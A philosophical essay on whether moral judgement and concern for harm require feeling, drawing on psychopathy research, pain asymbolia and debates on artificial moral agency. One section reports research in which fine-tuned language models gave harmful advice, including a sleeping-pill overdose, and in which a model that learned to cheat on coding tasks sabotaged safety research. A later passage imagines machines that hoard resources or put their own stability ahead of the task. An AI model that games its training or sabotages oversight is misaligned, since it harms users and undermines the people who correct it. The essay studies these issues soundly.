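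Using a word reliably is different from understanding what it refers to, even for colour. Many of the blind adults in the colour studies were unsure what colour bananas are, but they could explain why stop signs should all match. The woman with the machine would name the colour of every banana correctly, but she might have no idea why stop signs match.

Smith's view of the amoralist is a form of internalism about moral judgement, which is separate from the internalism about reasons that Kahane attacked. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* explains, internalists about moral judgement hold that nobody can sincerely judge that they ought to do something without being at least somewhat motivated to do it. Other desires can outweigh the motivation, and many internalists allow that depression or weakness of will can remove it. But internalists think that someone who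 is simply indifferent must be insincere or must not understand what they are saying. An unrepentant criminal hoping for a shorter sentence, for instance, may tell the court that he knows what he did was "wrong".

Externalists think that the amoralist is possible. They hold that a moral judgement motivates people only if they also have a suitable desire, such as sympathy or a wish to be good. Most people have such desires, which is why judgement and motivation usually go together. The encyclopedia gives the example of a woman who has spent twenty years helping the sick and poor. She decides that she has done enough and loses all motivation to continue, but still thinks that she ought to. She presumably still understands the word "ought".

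Bromwich replies for the internalists with a case adapted from the philosopher Tyler Burge. Albert can pick out sofas as well as anyone, but he believes that they are works of art or religious objects and that most would collapse if someone sat on them. He uses the word correctly without understanding what a sofa is, so an amoralist might do the same with "wrong". The example shows that understanding requires more than correct use, which is all Bromwich uses it for. Bromwich acknowledges that anyone could discover Albert's strange theory by talking to him, while an amoralist might explain perfectly well why stabbing people is wrong.

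The dispute is part of a larger puzzle. Smith's *The Refined Moral Problem* sets out three claims that are each plausible but seem inconsistent: moral judgements express beliefs about matters of fact, people who make them are normally motivated to act on them, and motivation requires a desire, which is separate from any belief. If the third claim is true, a learner could learn every fact about harm that text contains and still have no tendency to prevent harm.

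Both sides accept that a person indifferent to harm could apply the word "harmful" correctly. Someone deciding whether to rely on that person's verdicts has more reason to care whether they would stay correct in new cases than whether philosophers would call them "judgements". Smith's comparison is too generous to the amoralist here. The blind woman's machine responds to the light itself, so it works on objects that nobody has ever seen. No machine detects harm in this way, and an amoralist who had merely learned what other people condemn would have no basis for a verdict on a case people had not yet considered.

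Being moved by harm might also help someone judge it accurately. In *Psychopathy, Empathy, and Moral Motivation*, Denham (2011) examines the philosopher Iris Murdoch's claim that people can make reliable moral evaluations only if they are morally responsive. Being responsive could improve judgement by making people pay closer attention. A nurse who cares about her patients looks again at the one who has gone quiet, so she has more evidence to judge from than a colleague who wants to finish the round.

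### Psychopathic traits and knowing right from wrong

Researchers have looked for real amoralists among people with marked psychopathic traits, which include callousness, shallow emotions and a history of antisocial behaviour. In 1993 the psychologist Robert Hare compared the psychopath to a colour-blind driver who has learned that the "stop" light is at the top. Larsen (2020) quotes the comparison in *Psychopathy as moral blindness* and traces similar ones through the history of the field. Hare's driver would read traffic lights correctly until he reached a set mounted sideways. If the comparison is right, people with these traits should answer familiar moral questions well but make mistakes on less familiar ones.

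A 1995 study by the psychologist James Blair seemed to support this view. He asked ten psychopathic offenders in British secure hospitals, and ten other offenders, about stories in which children misbehaved. Some of the acts had a victim, such as hitting another child, while others only broke a rule, such as talking in class. Most people say that talking would be fine if the teacher allowed it, but that hitting would still be wrong. The psychopathic offenders did not make this distinction, and they mentioned the victim's welfare less often when explaining their answers.

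Oddly, they erred by being too strict. They tended to say that talking in class would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it. This may be because they were trying to impress the people who decided when they could leave, and condemning everything seemed the safest way to do that.

In 2012, Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl asked 109 prisoners to identify which acts on a list would be wrong even without a rule against them. They told the prisoners how many such acts there were, so the prisoners could not simply condemn everything. Overall psychopathy scores did not predict how well the prisoners did, but scores on some components of psychopathy did, as did IQ. The researchers concluded that there was too little evidence to say that psychopathic people can't know what is morally wrong.

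Maaike Cima, Franca Tonnaer and Marc Hauser had drawn a bolder conclusion in 2010, which Larsen quotes: "psychopaths know what is right or wrong, but simply don't care". They gave moral dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 people who had committed no crime, and the three groups gave similar answers. The experiment measured only judgements, so it supports the claim that psychopaths know right from wrong more than the claim that they don't care. The evidence that these men didn't care came from their diagnoses and criminal records.

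People can also give similar answers for different reasons. Someone who would kill one person to save five may care a great deal about the five, or may just not mind killing, and a single answer to one dilemma isn't enough to tell which. *Psychopathy and Moral-Dilemma Judgment* describes a method that varies the dilemmas to separate sensitivity to consequences, sensitivity to moral rules, and a general preference for doing nothing.

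*Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2018) combines 23 studies covering 4,376 people. It reports a small but statistically significant relation between psychopathy and abnormal moral judgement. This result fits neither the claim that psychopaths are morally blind nor the claim that their judgement is entirely normal.

Caring less about harm does not necessarily make people worse at recognising that something is wrong. In *Relations among psychopathy, moral competence, and moral intuitions*, Gay, Vitacco and colleagues studied 121 students and 205 other members of the public. Those with more psychopathic traits were less concerned about preventing harm and promoting justice, but their moral judgement was no worse.

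Most researchers who study psychopathy and morality ask about physical harm, such as injuring someone. Three studies that also covered frightening people found that psychopathic traits impaired judgements about causing fear but hardly affected judgements about physical harm. Rules against injuring people are easy to learn and state, and the injuries are usually visible. Fear is harder to see, and many researchers think that people with psychopathic traits feel less of it. The result suggests that a missing or weakened feeling may affect judgements about that feeling and leave most other judgements of harm alone.

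People with psychopathic traits are an imperfect model of a system that feels nothing. Larsen notes that studies of empathy in psychopathy have had mixed results and that researchers generally don't think empathy is absent. They have also felt pain, hunger and anger. The studies show that concern for others can be weak while moral knowledge remains largely intact, but all the participants learned what they know about morality in lives that included their own suffering.

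Smith argued that someone who judges an act right and isn't moved to do it is irrational. Zarpentine uses the research on psychopaths to argue against Smith's broader claim that moral requirements are requirements of reason. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) still thinks that people's most basic desires may be open to rational criticism, but accepts that his earlier book was wrong about how. If such criticism can't lead to concern for others, making a model better at reasoning would not by itself make it care about the people it reasons about.

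### Feeling pain without minding it

People with pain asymbolia, a rare condition that usually follows brain damage, can tell that something is painful and roughly where, but it doesn't bother them. In 1928 the neurologists Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel described a woman who smiled when they pricked her palm. She said it hurt, then held the hand out and turned it so they could prick the other side.

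She reported her pain accurately, and in that respect knew more about it than anyone with congenital insensitivity to pain (CIP) could. But this knowledge did not protect her. Her case is hard to explain if a painful sensation always brings an understanding of why to avoid it.

The philosopher Nikola Grahek took such cases to show that pain has separable parts, and that without its unpleasantness it no longer moves people. The philosopher Colin Klein explains them differently. Some patients with asymbolia also fail to react when someone threatens them or makes as if to hit them. Klein suggests that they feel ordinary pain but have stopped caring about their bodies, so a warning about the body no longer matters to them. On Klein's account, giving a machine a pain signal would achieve little unless the machine already had some concern for what the signal was meant to protect.

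By contrast, the more empathic patients in Danziger's studies seem to have cared about other people's pain without ever having felt any themselves. Together, the two conditions suggest that the bodily sensation is neither necessary for concern about pain nor enough to produce it. They don't show that concern can exist without any feeling at all, since Danziger's patients had emotions. The classic reports on asymbolia describe how patients responded to their own pain, not how well they judged other people's.

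Damage to another part of the brain seems to separate moral knowledge from motivation more directly. The philosopher Adina Roskies has argued against internalism by citing patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead. Some of them can say what a person ought to do in a hypothetical case, but they make reckless or inconsiderate choices in their own lives and show little of the usual physical arousal when they see upsetting pictures. An internalist could reply that these patients merely repeat moral views they formed before the injury. Even if they do, they formed those views while they still had normal emotional responses. Their cases are evidence that moral knowledge can outlast the feelings that usually accompany it, but not that it could develop without them.

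### The same knowledge put to harmful use

Researchers can change what a language model does with its knowledge while leaving almost all of that knowledge in place, which no one could do to a person. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with a program and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw, without warning the user. The examples contained no opinions about people or ethics.

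The researchers then asked the model ordinary questions unrelated to code. On eight chosen questions, it gave disturbing answers about 20 per cent of the time, while the original model never did. Its answers included a claim that AI should enslave humans and a suggestion that a bored user take a large dose of sleeping pills. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment, because training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour had produced many others.

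They also trained a model on the same flawed code but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. This model did not become misaligned, so the flaws themselves can't have caused the change. The change depended on whether writing the flawed code meant harming someone who trusted the assistant. The model could respond to that difference only if it already represented something about deceiving and harming people.

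The sleeping pills example shows the same thing. The model had learned that an overdose is dangerous from the text it read earlier, not from the 6,000 pieces of code, and before the extra training it would have used that knowledge to warn people. Similarly, a pharmacist can use her knowledge of lethal doses to protect her customers or to poison them.

Later work makes it unlikely that the extra training damaged the model's concept of harm so that it no longer knew the pills were dangerous. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. Their models gave misaligned answers up to 40 per cent of the time, and over 99 per cent of their answers were coherent. A model confused about harm should sometimes warn people about things that are safe, but these models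 gave advice that someone would choose if they wanted to do damage.

The effect is also easy to reverse. Researchers at OpenAI found in 2025 that further training on a few hundred harmless examples restored normal behaviour. That is far too little text to teach a model what harm is, so the model presumably already had the concept. They also found internal features corresponding to kinds of character, including a "toxic persona" that became more active in misaligned models. On this account, a model that has read about both kind and cruel people can write as either, and training on insecure code makes it more likely to write as a cruel one.

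In November 2025, Anthropic reported a related result from training closer to what companies normally do. A model that learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to sabotage safety research and to reason about harmful goals. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. As with the security class, the model generalised from what the behaviour implied about whoever was doing it.

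For practical purposes, a language model's motive is whatever makes it tend to use its knowledge for or against the people it affects. The model may not want anything and may only be imitating a desire, as an actor does when playing a murderer. But someone who takes the pills will be just as ill whether the advice came from a desire or an imitation of one.

Emergent misalignment is a serious problem for the fourth premise because it affects verdicts as well as actions. A model that has the concept of harm and uses it to choose its recommendations can still answer a request for its opinion with the claim that people ought to be enslaved. It is a worse judge than the original model, although both learned about harm from the same text. So an adequate concept of harm is not enough for adequate judgement, at least if a judge has to report its conclusions honestly. Zhao and colleagues' finding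 that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal also supports this conclusion.

This doesn't show that the misaligned model was missing feeling. The original GPT-4o gave none of the disturbing answers, and nothing suggests that it felt more than the misaligned version did. Training had given the original a tendency to use what it knew about harm to avoid causing harm. Feeling doesn't guarantee that tendency in people either, since torturers usually know from experience what pain is like, and some use that knowledge to choose their methods.

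### Whether a moral agent must be able to feel

Some philosophers think a tendency of this kind still falls short of what morality requires. In 2021 Carissa Véliz argued that algorithms are "moral zombies". Philosophers use "zombie" for an imaginary being that behaves just like a person but has no experiences. She argues that nobody can understand what it means to inflict pain without having felt pain. A being that feels nothing may have a list of values with a number beside each, but it can't value anything, so it can't act for moral reasons. On this view, the extra training changed only which list GPT-4o followed.

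Semler's thesis *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), which Véliz co-supervised, argues that a moral agent does not need to be conscious. Semler considers four abilities that moral agency plausibly requires: acting intentionally, having moral concepts, responding to moral reasons, and understanding morality. She argues that a being could have each of them without any conscious experience.

Semler discusses concepts using an example from the philosopher Raffaele Rodogno that is almost the same as Smith's. Rodogno imagined a blind woman with a device that identifies the light frequencies of everything she touches. He argued that she would miss some of what "red" means, including its connections with moods, and that a being without moral emotions would similarly miss part of what "wrong" means. Semler replies that the woman could learn that blue makes people feel calm, and might even work out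 for herself that red suggests anger because it is the colour of fire and blood. The research on blind people and colour words supports this reply, since many blind people learn to associate red with heat and blue with cold.

Semler similarly argues that we think about someone else's pain from the outside, using a concept of pain. She sees no reason why a being would need to have felt pain to have that concept. A person who has never lost anyone, for example, still has the concept of grief.

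Véliz argued that a moral agent must "feel the pull" of the reasons that move it. Semler accepts that people often do, but thinks Véliz mistakes something common for something necessary. Suppose someone has to choose between a short route that would injure a bystander and a longer one that would not. To respond to the reason for taking the longer route, he must notice the bystander, count the injury against the short route, and be able to change his route because of it. If he did all that without feeling anything, Semler doesn't think we would call him unresponsive to reasons. Feelings can also pull people towards the wrong choice.

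Semler's treatment of motivation is less satisfying. She points out that most philosophers reject the idea that people act only for their own pleasure, so people must be able to do the right thing without expecting to feel good about it. This is fair, but someone who helps a stranger without expecting pleasure may still be moved by the concern they feel. Semler allows that a being without consciousness would need something else to motivate it, such as a goal, and emergent misalignment shows how easily training can give a model the wrong one.

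Several of her examples also rely on people who already have feelings. She argues that having been sad does not enable someone to understand depression, and that someone who has never been a refugee can still understand why being one matters morally. Both claims seem true, but the person who has never been a refugee has been frightened, homesick or cold, so these examples are little evidence about a being that has never felt anything.

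Véliz's position has the opposite difficulty. If understanding the infliction of pain required having felt that kind of pain, people with CIP would not understand why it is wrong to burn someone, and they clearly do. She could reasonably answer that emotional pain is close enough, but she would be conceding that people can extend their understanding from one bad experience to very different ones. The dispute would then be about how far knowledge can go without any bad experience to extend it from, which neither argument settles.

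The two philosophers also disagree less about today's systems than they seem to. Semler argues that current AI systems are not moral agents, because they lack genuine mental states and have only a minimal level of moral competence. She argues that handing moral decisions to them is wrong even when their answers are reliable and accurate, because what should have been somebody's moral action becomes mere behaviour. Both philosophers ask what it takes to be an agent that can act morally and take responsibility. A hospital doesn't need such an agent to check whether Tom's pump is connected, since an ordinary alarm would have woken the anaesthetist.

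### Giving machines something to lose

If feelings help people to care about harm, engineers could try to build something like feelings into machines. In 2019 the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed making robots from soft materials that can be damaged, and having them keep their internal conditions within safe limits, as a body does with its temperature. Such a robot would have a stake in what it did. They suggested linking its good or bad states to those of others so that it would treat people well.

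Also in 2019, the roboticist Minoru Asada proposed giving robots a nervous system that detects damage, and then a mirroring mechanism that would produce a similar state in them when they saw someone else get hurt. He hoped that empathy and eventually morality could develop from this. The proposal depends on the theory that people understand others' pain by mirroring it, which studies of people with congenital insensitivity to pain support only in part.

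Leonardo Christov-Moore and colleagues argued in 2023 that a machine that predicts people's feelings but has nothing at stake would resemble a sociopath, and that making it vulnerable could help prevent this. Kadambi and colleagues applied the idea to language models in 2025. They call the missing element internal embodiment, meaning a system continually tracks its own internal state and keeps it stable. They propose tests in which a model has an energy level and a temperature, faces stressors such as pain, and must sometimes rest or look for food.

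The best evidence for these proposals comes from a simulation by Naoto Yoshida and Kingson Man, which Kadambi and colleagues cite. Simple artificial agents learned by trial and error to keep their own energy at a healthy level. In one version, an agent could observe its partner's energy level. In another, the partner's state also affected the agent's own, so the agent was worse off when its partner was low on energy. The agents learned to help only when their states were linked in this way, not when they could only observe their partner.

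This looks like direct evidence against the fourth premise, but a small calculation shows how much of the result follows from the set-up. Suppose that sharing food costs an agent 2 points of energy and gives its partner 5, and that a fraction *k* of whatever happens to the partner also happens to the agent. Sharing then changes the agent's own state by

5*k* − 2

With no link, *k* is 0 and sharing only loses the agent 2 points, so it keeps the food however clearly it sees that its partner is starving. Sharing leaves the agent better off only when *k* is above 0.4. But a programmer could get the same behaviour by programming an agent with no internal state to maximise its partner's energy. The simulation shows that knowledge of someone's need has to be connected to an agent's goals before the agent will act on it, but not that the connection has to run through the agent's own well-being. Nothing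 suggests that these agents felt anything.

The calculation also shows how vulnerability could backfire. At any *k* below 0.4, an agent with needs hoards the food, while an agent without needs would have no reason to. One of Kadambi and colleagues' proposed tests rewards a model for keeping itself stable even when this conflicts with its assigned task. This may be a good way to measure whether a model tracks its internal state, but few patients would want their messages answered by a system that had learned to put its own stability ahead of the task.

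Even a strong link between a machine's state and a user's pain might not make the machine help. A person who finds someone else's distress unbearable can comfort them or leave the room. A machine whose state worsened whenever a user described pain could improve that state by treating the user, changing the subject or ending the conversation. It might also cut the link, as one of Brand's patients did when he disconnected the wire because his artificial pain signal got in the way. To prevent this, designers would have to make the machine care about the user's pain as well as its own discomfort, which the link was supposed to do.

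Nobody seems to have shown that a simulated body makes a language model better at judging harm. Kadambi and colleagues say that internal embodiment in the biological sense has not yet been applied to models that handle both language and images. A fair test would compare two versions of a model, one with an internal state that other people's distress could worsen and one trained directly to prevent that distress. If the first did no better on unfamiliar cases, or detected no more of the harm that users mention in passing, there would be little reason to add the internal state.

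The proposals also face a moral objection. A machine that felt pain could suffer, and a company could run thousands of copies of it. Largely for this reason, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger called in 2021 for a ban until 2050 on research that aims at or knowingly risks creating artificial consciousness. Designers could try to avoid the danger by building a pain signal that changes a machine's behaviour without being felt. But if Véliz is right, such a signal would not help the machine understand what it means to hurt someone. The machine may not need a pain signal if, contrary to her view, it can understand this without feeling pain.
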